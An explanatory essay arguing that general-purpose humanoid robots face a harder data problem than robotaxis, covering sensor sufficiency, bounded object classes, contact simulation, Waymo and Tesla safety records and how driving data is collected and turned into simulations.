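# Why Humanoid Robots Face a Harder Data Problem than Robotaxis: Sensors, Corner Cases and Simulation

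## What robotaxis and humanoid robots each have to learn

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. A humanoid robot is a machine of roughly human proportions, with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, that its makers hope will do jobs people now do by hand. Robotaxis are in daily commercial use. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs them in 11 cities, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). Humanoids are mostly still in trials and narrow jobs. Agility Robotics keeps its warehouse humanoid, Digit, inside enclosures, away from human workers. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots of every shape for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots that only have to get around already deliver food and inspect remote infrastructure, while most tasks that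 involve handling or assembling objects remain in the lab.

Engineers treat each machine as a control problem. At any moment, the machine and its surroundings are in some state, which includes the position, speed, weight and friction of everything relevant to the task. The sensors return an observation, a partial and noisy view of that state. A policy is the program that turns observations into actions, and its designers want the policy with the highest expected score on the task.

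A robotaxi has one task, to get from A to B without touching anything, and only a few outputs to control: steering, acceleration and braking. A humanoid's list of tasks is open-ended. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the excitement about humanoids comes from the idea of a machine that can do any manual task a human can. A humanoid also has many more outputs to control. A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, and some robot hands have as many as 27, according to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). A pair of those hands has more than fifty, not counting the arms or legs. And a humanoid has to make contact with objects on purpose to do its tasks.

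Contact also explains why the acrobatics in humanoid videos are a poor guide to usefulness. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything." Picking up a bag of crisps is harder because the bag changes shape as the robot grips it.

### Learning from people, from trial and error, and from simulators

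Imitation learning is one of the two main ways to produce a policy from data. Engineers record a human or another expert doing the task, often by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation), and train the policy to copy the actions. The policy can drift, because a small error puts the machine in a situation slightly outside the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple, smooth policies this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look well behaved. When a model copies discrete symbols, such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. Steering angles and grip forces are both continuous, so the result is relevant to both cars and humanoids.

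In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error against a score. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains that engineers usually do this in simulation because the method needs a great many attempts and feedback from a real robot may be incomplete or late. Real robots also break. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes how this method gives current humanoids their fluid walk. Engineers run countless simulations of the robot's body until a neural network can coordinate and balance it, then load the network onto the robot.

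No simulator is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two gaps that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one, both in how things move and in what the sensors return. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's expected score in simulation and its expected score in reality. Robot builders mostly mean the performance gap when they speak of a sim-to-real gap. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy is robust to the differences. It can also be large, because a policy may get its high simulated score by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

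### The argument from three premises

The case that humanoids face the harder data problem rests on three claims about driving:

1. Engineers have a set of sensors that they know to be sufficient for the task.
2. The things on and around a road that matter to a driver form a bounded set.
3. Simulation can cover most of the situations that a car will meet.

According to this argument, all three are false for general-purpose humanoids. If that is right, a driving company knows what to record and can use a simulator to fill many of the gaps in its data. A humanoid company has to guess which signals its robots should record and which objects they should practise on, and it cannot count on simulation to make up for a bad guess.

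The roboticist Matthias Plappert argued along these lines in 2026, and others have made parts of the case. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* states that "humanoids have a harder job than cars" because homes and construction sites vary far more than highways. Fortune's *Beyond the CES hype* (2026) adds that the habits of the people who live in each home also vary. Newman's list of obstacles supports the first denial in particular, since no robot hand yet matches the human one, with its roughly 17,000 touch sensors, on sensitivity, strength and reliability together. Marko Bjelonic, who heads the delivery-robot company Rivr, gave a further reason in Axios' *Future of Mobility*: cars with human drivers already carry cameras that collect data.

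"Sufficient" and "bounded" are doing a lot of work here, and both need a definition before anyone can test the premises.

### When sensors are sufficient

For a given task, set of operating conditions and scoring method, let F be the best expected score any policy could reach if it received the full state at every moment. Let S be the best expected score any policy could reach if it received only the history of sensor readings. The sensors are sufficient, with tolerance ε, if F − S ≤ ε.

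The tolerance is there because a learner with a partial view usually can't reach F. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls the full-state policy "generally unattainable" for such a learner. Nobody can compute F for a city street either, so in practice engineers use an outside standard, such as the crash rate of human drivers, and check whether some policy meets it.

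Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) set out to bound S in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. S is a maximum over all policies, regardless of the network's size or training. The performance of any working policy is therefore a lower bound on S, and a system that works proves that its sensors are sufficient. Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they operate, which proves that their sensors are sufficient for those roads and conditions. A system's failure does not prove that its sensors are insufficient, because a better policy might succeed with the same readings.

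*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives an example of this. A controller steers a quantity it can observe while a hidden quantity keeps disturbing the first. The best policy that reacts only to the current reading incurs a total penalty 10.4% higher than that of an ideal controller with a full view, so the sensor is not the main problem. But the average update of a standard reinforcement learning method comes to rest at a different policy, whose penalty is a further 35% higher. The method relies on a running estimate of the future penalty from each reading, and that estimate has no term for the hidden quantity. It therefore attributes the effect of the hidden disturbances to large readings and penalizes them much too steeply (a curvature of 16.7, where the true figure is 1.11), which makes the policy overcorrect. In Gözel's experiments,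 making the learner look further ahead before relying on its own estimates helped, but giving it a memory did not.

This is a toy problem, and its policies have no memory, so the 10.4% is not quite F − S. But it shows how an engineer could blame a robot's failure on its sensor and buy a better one without fixing the original fault.

Showing that a sensor is not sufficient requires an upper bound on S. Majumdar and colleagues derive one from how well the robot could do without the sensor and how much information the sensor carries about the state. In one of their simulations, a robot picks one of ten paths past six randomly placed cylinders. With a depth sensor that measures distance along five rays, no policy can get through safely more than 79% of the time (the bound holds with 95% confidence). A neural network with a 50-ray sensor succeeded about 86% of the time, so the five-ray sensor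 is worse for this task whatever software uses it. The method requires a noise model for the sensor and a short list of possible actions, so it is still far from handling a working kitchen.

So when critics deny the first premise for humanoids, they are best read as saying that we don't know whether today's sensors are enough. No general-purpose robot exists to show that some set of sensors suffices, and nobody has established a minimum requirement that today's sets fail to meet.

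Whether sensors are sufficient also depends on the task. Majumdar and colleagues include a puzzle in which a robot somewhere in a row of cells must reach a goal without falling into lava. Moving left, right and right again works from every starting cell, so the robot needs no sensor. For a car with one task, a single proof that its sensors suffice covers much of what it needs. A humanoid's sensors would have to suffice for every job on an open-ended list, and a new job may require a new proof. Quanta Magazine gives the example of two eggs, one ordinary and one solid steel, which need very different grips.

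Teleoperation provides a good counterargument. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it. A person counts as a policy under the definition above, so if the operator uses only data from the robot's own sensors, each completed chore shows that those sensors suffice for it. This shifts some of the blame from the sensors to the software, though the sensors may still be inadequate for working at a useful speed or for chores that nobody has tried.

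A sufficient set of sensors may also include some that the machine doesn't need. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) calls a system "minimal sufficient" if removing anything from it would make the task unsolvable. Whether cameras alone are enough for driving remains one of the industry's biggest debates, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports.

### What "bounded" means, and the case of the sofa

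The second premise means that roads contain few behaviour-relevant classes of object, even though almost any kind of object can end up on a road, for example by falling off a lorry. Two objects belong to the same class for a given task if swapping one for the other, at the same place, size and speed, would not change the right action. A task is bounded if a short list of such classes, each with a few measurable attributes, is enough to choose what to do.

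Waymo's software takes roughly this form. According to the engineering newsletter ByteByteGo, it maintains explicit lists of objects and their attributes, and a description of lanes and how they connect. The bound is only approximate, however, because the system also includes a vision-language model for rare situations that call for background knowledge, such as a burning vehicle. Even a short list of classes allows an enormous number of combinations, which account for much of the remaining difficulty in driving.

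To a robotaxi, a sofa lying on the road is an obstacle with a position, a size and perhaps a speed. The car should brake or go around it, as it should for a wardrobe of similar size, and it does not need to estimate the weight of either.

To move the sofa into the next room, a robot has to account for its weight and where that weight sits. It has to find places to grip that will not tear or come away, and the softness of the upholstery determines how far its fingers sink before they hold anything. If the sofa is 85 cm deep and 70 cm high and the doorway is 80 cm wide, the sofa will not fit through upright and end first. It will fit if the robot tips it onto its back, with 5 cm to spare on each side, but the grips that worked before may now be underneath. The robot would need a different plan for a wardrobe of the same dimensions.

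The two cases differ in the task, not the sofa, and a car would do no better at the robot's job. In Quanta Magazine, Pulkit Agrawal of MIT asks readers to imagine moving a chair with a car. This is manageable if the car moves slowly enough, because controlling position is then sufficient and controlling force matters less. Many robots that handle objects use the same approach, which is one reason they are slow.

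Household objects fall into many more classes than road users do. Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, described to Understanding AI a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and is then given a backpack with buckles. Any object detector would label both "backpack", but the robot's hands have to move differently for each. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, the robot company Galbot had to retrain its robot for each new item on the shelves, although the company says this takes only five minutes per item.

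### What a simulator has to reproduce

Avoiding contact also makes driving easier to simulate. A driving simulator must produce realistic sensor readings, the motion of the car on its tyres and the behaviour of other road users. It can leave out most of the physics of objects pressing against each other, because a good drive involves almost no such contact.

A manipulation simulator has to get this part right, which Aljalbout and colleagues explain is hard because real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with relative speed, and a contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To keep the computation fast, simulators use simplified models, such as contact at single points or an imaginary spring and damper between two surfaces. These models can produce forces that do not exist in reality and grasps that are unstable for no physical reason, so a policy that learns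 from them may drop the real object.

Driving is hard to simulate too, because city streets are full of people. Aljalbout and colleagues also list human behaviour among the things that simulators reproduce badly, usually as simplified agents with preset motions and basic reactions. The third premise therefore depends on how well driving companies can simulate other road users. Whether it fails for humanoids depends on whether a policy can be made to tolerate inaccurate contact physics. Walking robots suggest that this is sometimes possible, though mostly for contact with a floor that doesn't move.

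### How much the comparison proves

Even if all three premises hold, driving has been slow to automate. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. A decade later, robotaxis serve a limited number of cities. A pessimist can argue that humanoid robots, which lack the three advantages, should take even longer.

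Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, disagrees in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, an interview on the state of humanoid robotics. He accepts that generalisation, or working reliably with new objects in new places, has always been the hard part of robotics. But he argues that a robot that drops a fragile object does far less harm than a car that hits somebody, and that developers can choose tasks and hardware that reduce the danger further. The robot's software is also much simpler than a traditional self-driving system. Levine expects useful deployment in less than ten years.

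This reply leaves the three premises intact but changes the standard the robot has to meet. A robot that folds towels can have a much larger ε than a car at a junction, and a developer who picks the task also picks how many classes of object the robot will meet. That seems right, and it fits Rivière and Denain's finding that warehouse picking robots already exceed 99% reliability, in surroundings that their owners can design around them. The reply is weaker for general-purpose humanoids, whose appeal is that nobody has to choose the task in advance.

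The choice of task also affects the data. In Levine's account, a robot can start sooner in a structured workplace, but each hour of its experience is less useful because conditions there vary less. A robot in people's homes would encounter varied conditions from the first day, if it were safe and competent enough to be there.

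## Waymo and Tesla: which sensors are enough for driving

The first premise is that engineers know of a set of sensors that is enough for driving. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage and crashes, so outsiders can compare its cars with human drivers. Tesla, whose robotaxis rely on cameras and have no lidar, is betting that a much smaller set is enough.

### What a Waymo car measures

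Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and an array of external microphones (Waymo, 2024). The sensors' fields of view overlap on every side of the car and reach up to 500 metres.

Only the cameras can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. But a camera depends on light from elsewhere, so it struggles in darkness and direct glare, and raindrops, grime or ice can cover the lens. It also returns a flat image, so software has to estimate distances. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera that has a built-in cleaning system and can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into it.

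Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Because it supplies its own light, it works by day or night. Waymo puts short-range lidars around the car for situations where centimetres matter, such as a car door opening nearby. But lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Rain, snow and fog can block its pulses, and very reflective signs can distort its measurements.

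Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust. It measures speed as well as distance, but at a lower resolution. The microphones can often pick up a siren and the direction it is moving in before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

Glare can blind the cameras while lidar and radar keep working, and in thick fog only radar still works. But lidar and radar can't fully replace the cameras, because only the cameras can read traffic lights.

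The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors observe the road. The map is most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and it lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called such maps a mistake because a car that needs one will fail when the road changes. Waymo responds that the map is only one of several inputs and that the company updates it continuously. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about the sensors and the map together.

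### The safety record and how Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's published figures cover 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo uses police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had. People crash more in the dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights each part by how much its own cars drive there.

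It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The per-vehicle rate is the fair one to compare with a robotaxi's.

Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. This correction favours Waymo, and a national estimate may not fit these cities, but Waymo's rate is lower even without it. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a corrected human rate of 3.77. With only police-reported crashes counted, the human rate is about 2.56, and Waymo's is still 74% lower. Waymo applies no such correction to crashes that set off an airbag, and its rate for those is 82% lower than the human rate.

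The reduction varies widely by crash type. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected under the human benchmark. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 88 and 169. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, but presumably many of these collisions involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which better sensors can do little to prevent.

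The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real road crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million miles was 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

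The two analyses found similar reductions in injury crashes, with IIHS putting the figure at 81%. Their results for individual cities appear to differ more. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports reductions of 90% and 84% for those cities, but its figures cover only injury crashes and include many more recent miles. Waymo's advantage seems to be larger for more serious crashes.

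### What the record leaves out

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers as well, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark also includes old cars, but an insurance study covering 25 million miles compared Waymo with newer ones separately. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

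The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day, and its cities get almost no snow. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction closures in 2026. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for anyone to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different worry in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which means many of the 271 million miles were driven with a product that no longer exists. The sensors have changed too. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek, and the current one began driverless operation only in February 2026, after Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the older, larger sensor set, though the evidence for the current set is growing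 by millions of miles a week.

Reimer also points out that remote staff help the cars when they have trouble. That is a fair objection to calling the cars autonomous, but it matters less for the question of which sensors are enough. A helper who sees only what the car's sensors transmit counts as part of the policy, like the operator of a teleoperated robot.

The record shows that Waymo's sensors and map are sufficient, by the standard of ordinary human drivers, for city streets without snow. That is enough for the first premise to hold where robotaxis mostly operate, though it doesn't show that driving in general is solved.

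### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Until the mid-2010s, nearly everyone in the field expected self-driving cars to combine several types of sensor. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how Tesla broke with this view. At a company event in April 2019, Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, reminded the audience that they had driven there by sight: "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". He added that signs, lights and lane markings are made for people to look at, so the information is visual, and that lidar was a crutch that gave a false sense of progress.

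This argument is stronger than it may sound. People drive mainly by sight, which shows that eyes, with some help from other senses, are enough to drive as well as a human. Drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose their grip, but a car can detect these with a microphone and a motion sensor, without lidar.

The step from human eyes to cameras is harder to justify. Miller notes that the eye switches to a separate set of receptors in dim light, where cameras still cannot match it. Human drivers also show only that a brain can drive by sight, not whether anyone can write software that does the same. Driving as safely as people may not be enough either. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

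Tesla's other argument was cost. In 2019 a Waymo might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, by Miller's account, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Much of that price gap has since closed. An early automotive lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, but by 2020 the same manufacturer offered models for around $500 in volume. By 2030, according to industry projections, a full set of sensors with several lidars might add only $2,000 to $3,000 per vehicle.

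Musk has also argued that extra sensors cause trouble when their readings conflict. If the radar indicates an obstacle but the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose which reading to use, and the car may brake for nothing or fail to brake when it should.

The desert races held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, illustrate both the problem of conflicting sensor readings and the usual solution. In 2004 the most successful entrant, Sandstorm, had cameras, lidar and radar, and got 7.4 miles into a 142-mile course. Stanley, which won in 2005, completed 132 miles with a similar mix. Miller attributes the difference to Stanley's software, which could combine the readings into one consistent model of the surroundings. Relying on cameras alone avoids conflicts between different types of sensor, but leaves the car with no other sensor for detecting the cameras' mistakes.

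### Glare, fog, depth and redundancy

The crashes usually cited as evidence against cameras are poor evidence about camera-only cars, because they happened before Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and 2022. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas running the company's driver-assistance system hit the sides of white lorries in Florida, killing the Tesla drivers. Investigators found that the vision system had failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. If anything, these crashes show that a second type of sensor doesn't help unless the software uses it well.

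Four later Tesla crashes, in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, are more relevant. One killed a pedestrian in Arizona. After these crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into whether Tesla's supervised self-driving software could detect poor visibility and respond to it. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

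A camera-only car can respond to poor visibility as a sensible person does, by slowing down or stopping. Cars with lidar and radar sometimes have to do this too. Miller describes a Waymo that found a safe place to pull over in dense San Francisco fog and suspended the trip. Whether cameras are enough therefore depends partly on how we measure success. A car that parks whenever it can't see may do very well if only crashes count. But a taxi company also has to complete its trips, so a car that can keep driving through glare is worth more to it.

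Depth is a subtler problem for cameras. A camera system estimates distance by comparing views from two positions, or by comparing successive frames as the car moves. Tesla estimates that its cars can detect other vehicles about 250 metres ahead, or eight seconds of travel at 70 mph, which is enough range in clear weather. Cameras have more difficulty when something appears suddenly, such as a stationary car just over the brow of a hill. Lidar can measure the distance as soon as the stationary car is in view, while a camera system may need several frames. At 70 mph, the approaching car travels about three metres every tenth of a second.

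The case for redundancy applies even if cameras are usually good enough. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has designed its robotaxi so that either the cameras alone or the lidar and radar together could drive the car. If each of these two systems failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Joint failures would be more frequent in practice because the systems aren't fully independent. Fog, for example, affects lidar as well as cameras. But adding a ninth camera to a car with eight gains very little, because cameras in the same fog are likely to fail together.

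In August 2026, Waymo cited its 200 million miles in saying, "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough." The company told Axios that when it trained its models, visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed.

That result is believable, and it shows that lidar and radar provide information that the cameras lack, but not that cameras alone fall short of the human standard. A year earlier, Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who wrote the statement, was more careful. When Fortune (2025) asked whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, Thirumalai would not answer directly and said that nobody could compare the two systems statistically without shared safety metrics. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer.

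### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla is now running the experiment on public roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of the company, reports that Tesla began removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026 and that its driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September. Tesla reported launching the service in three Florida cities in July. It still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, where Waymo does.

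On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel. By the next day, NHTSA was in contact with the company about the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The regulator is also investigating the process and data Tesla used to certify that the vehicle meets federal standards (Holt, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*). That investigation is more about paperwork and vehicle standards than about cameras.

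Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars, all in Austin, the only city where Cybercabs run without supervision. Many of the crashes were minor, such as hitting a pothole at 5 mph or being rear-ended in traffic, but one sent someone to hospital.

Motorhead counts 24 crashes in Tesla's whole driverless fleet through September, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. That is about 12 per million miles, but it isn't directly comparable with the rate of 1.28 that IIHS calculated for Waymo. Tesla's 24 include every crash it had to report, while IIHS kept only the 22% of reports that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

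Comparing injury crashes is fairer, though still rough. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, two million miles would produce six or seven injury crashes. Motorhead mentions one among Tesla's driverless cars, but federal filings sometimes list injuries as unknown, and Tesla and Waymo drive on different streets. These figures are compatible with cameras being good enough, but they come from less than a hundredth of Waymo's mileage. Human drivers would be expected to have only about a third of one serious-injury crash in two million miles, so having none would be very weak evidence of safety.

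Motorhead found that a remote operator was driving in five of the crashes. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but that is because takeovers without a collision don't lead to crash reports. The cases do show that Tesla's software still gets stuck, and either the cameras or the policy that uses them could be the cause.

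Tesla's driving policy may be at fault. In its first month, in 2025, Tesla's robotaxi service had three crashes in about 7,000 miles, even with safety monitors on board. Its later driverless service had roughly one crash per 80,000 miles. Three crashes is a tiny sample, so the improvement may not be real. If it is, most of it must have come from better software or easier routes, because the cars still relied on cameras.

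### What a known set means for collecting data

At least one set of sensors is enough for city driving, but how small such a set can be is still an open question. Waymo is reducing its number of sensors and cut its cameras by more than half in one generation. Tesla may yet show that eight cameras are enough by achieving a record comparable to Waymo's.

For data collection, having a sufficient set of sensors matters much more than having the smallest one. A company that records everything from a sufficient set can find the smallest set later. For example, it can train a policy on its existing recordings without the lidar readings and measure how much worse the policy performs. But it can't recover readings that no sensor took.

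In 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns was ready to demonstrate a car that used video cameras to drive itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre journey. The cameras recorded only in black and white, so at roadworks the car could not tell yellow lines from the white ones they were painted over. More footage from the same cameras would not have helped, because the colour was missing from every frame.

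Waymo has much less reason to worry about this. It trains each new generation partly on the experience of earlier ones, and reports that this drastically reduces the miles it needs to train and validate the models. Old recordings need some adapting when cameras move or improve, but they still record the basic quantities the car needs. Tesla carries more risk. If cameras turn out to be insufficient, Tesla can still use its enormous archive to teach a car about signs, signals and other drivers, but the archive will contain no lidar measurements of distance to go with the pictures.

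Humanoid companies still have to guess what to record. A company could spend years filming people and robots at work, then discover that the job depended on something it never recorded, such as grip force.

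## How Waymo and Tesla collect and simulate driving

Once a driving company knows what to record, it can get the recordings cheaply. People buy cars to get around, and a car is useful for that before it can drive itself. If the car has cameras and a data connection, every trip can produce training data as a by-product.

The driver also supplies the labels. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to output the car's path over the next three seconds from camera images. The path the human driver actually took served as the right answer, so nobody had to label it by hand. People steer and brake with the same controls that the software will later use, so their actions need little conversion.

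A car's sensors also record how other road users move. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how useful these recordings are to Waymo. They trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users, then tested how well the models predicted the path of the Waymo car itself. Ten miles of these observations were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. The ratio might be worse for footage from other sources, since Waymo's cars recorded both kinds of data on the same trips.

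### Tesla's customers, and the customers humanoids lack

Tesla has the largest supply of by-product data among the companies discussed here. It had delivered more than 10 million cars by October 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). Tesla says its American fleet has over three million cars, which their owners drive manually for more than 30 billion miles a year.

Worldwide, 1.74 million customers pay or have paid for Tesla's FSD (Supervised), software that steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) takes this figure from Tesla's third-quarter results. It excludes free trials and is 67% higher than a year earlier. *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports that the software had driven 10 billion miles by 4 May and was adding about 29 million a day in late April. *FSD累计行驶超150亿英里，技术壁垒到底有多高？* (底盘研究组, 2026),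 a machine-written article, puts the total at over 15 billion by the end of September. This is plausible, since the April rate alone would have brought it above 14 billion.

Every second that an owner drives by hand is a demonstration. While FSD is driving, the useful human input comes when the owner takes over, because copying FSD's own actions would mostly teach it what it already does. Takeovers are rarer, but they show how to recover from the software's mistakes, which helps with the drift that affects imitation learning.

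Musk had said that Tesla would need about 10 billion miles of real driving before its cars could drive safely without supervision. Nearly five months after Tesla passed that mark, its driverless mileage was still less than a hundredth of Waymo's. Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", because a human supervisor may handle unfamiliar situations without noticing. This view suits Waymo, which has no fleet of customer-owned cars, but its lead in driverless miles shows that the number of supervised miles is a poor measure of progress.

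A humanoid that cannot yet work has no such users. People can use a car without self-driving software, but few would buy a robot and wait for it to become useful. In the quarter when Tesla's total car deliveries passed 10 million, the company was building its first Optimus humanoids to production standard. Baniodeh and colleagues identify the difficulty and cost of collecting human demonstrations as a major obstacle to larger models for robots that handle objects.

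The Waymo study used 447,000 hours of driving. Recording that many hours by teleoperation would take more than 220 people working full time for a year, each with a robot. Tesla's American owners together drive that much in about four hours, assuming they average 30 mph.

But Waymo didn't have owners to do this work either. The drivers in its study were safety drivers, whom it had to employ before it had a robotaxi service to sell. It could then sell rides using the resulting policy, and *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A rich humanoid company could likewise pay for its first few hundred thousand hours of data, but it is unclear how many hours it would need before customers would pay for the rest.

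### Finding the useful seconds

Most driving is too uneventful to teach a policy much. In NVIDIA's dataset, 91.8% of the examples show a car keeping to its lane, 5.2% show turns and 3% show lane changes. Companies therefore need a way to find the interesting clips without having people watch all the footage.

Engineers can search driving clips by description. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted clips from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto into 23 scenario types, using information such as the planned route, the lane markings, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the car's own motion. With these labels, an engineer can search for every clip in which a car joins a main road from a side road.

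Companies can also search for mistakes. Waymo uses automated checks of its cars' behaviour and feedback from passengers and local residents to find driving that could have been better. Software then sorts the clips into categories. Tesla owners provide a similar signal when they take over from FSD, which marks the few seconds engineers would most want to see.

### From one recording to thousands of tests

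Engineers can also turn a good clip into a simulation. If a car cuts across three lanes of a freeway in front of a Waymo, for example, they start with the log of the event. The logs that Baniodeh and colleagues used list the position, heading, speed and size of every road user at each moment, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights.

They then rebuild the scene. Boxes on a map are enough to test how the software plans its path. Testing whether it also detects its surroundings correctly requires the simulator to produce the images and lidar readings that the car would have received. One method, 3D Gaussian splatting, fits a cloud of soft, coloured blobs to the recorded images and then renders them from new viewpoints. This works well near the original route, but the images degrade if the simulated car moves too far from it, because the cameras never recorded the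 scene from there.

Next, the engineers decide whether the other road users can react. In an open-loop replay, they only repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes harder than the car did in the recording, the lorry behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the car, a crash that a real driver might easily have avoided.

In closed-loop simulation, other road users can respond to the car, so the lorry driver can brake too. Baniodeh and colleagues filled their simulator with a mixture of replayed road users and simulated ones trained to imitate real behaviour. Ten times a second, the policy moved the car a little, the simulated road users responded, and the policy received the updated scene. Because the policy's actions affect what happens next, it can also learn by trial and error in this kind of simulator.

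Once the scene is running, engineers can vary the event, for example by making the other car cut in later or faster, or in the rain. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov describes turning one event into thousands or tens of thousands of variations.

Finally, the simulator scores the result. Zheng and colleagues gave safety and efficiency 25% of the score each, obeying the rules 20%, and comfort and navigation 15% each. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Without a rule about progress, a car could get a perfect safety score by staying still.

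### Waymo's generated worlds

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that generates scenes instead of reconstructing them (Waymo, 2026). It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a general-purpose system trained on a very large and varied collection of video. Waymo can therefore simulate things its cars have never recorded, including a tornado, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

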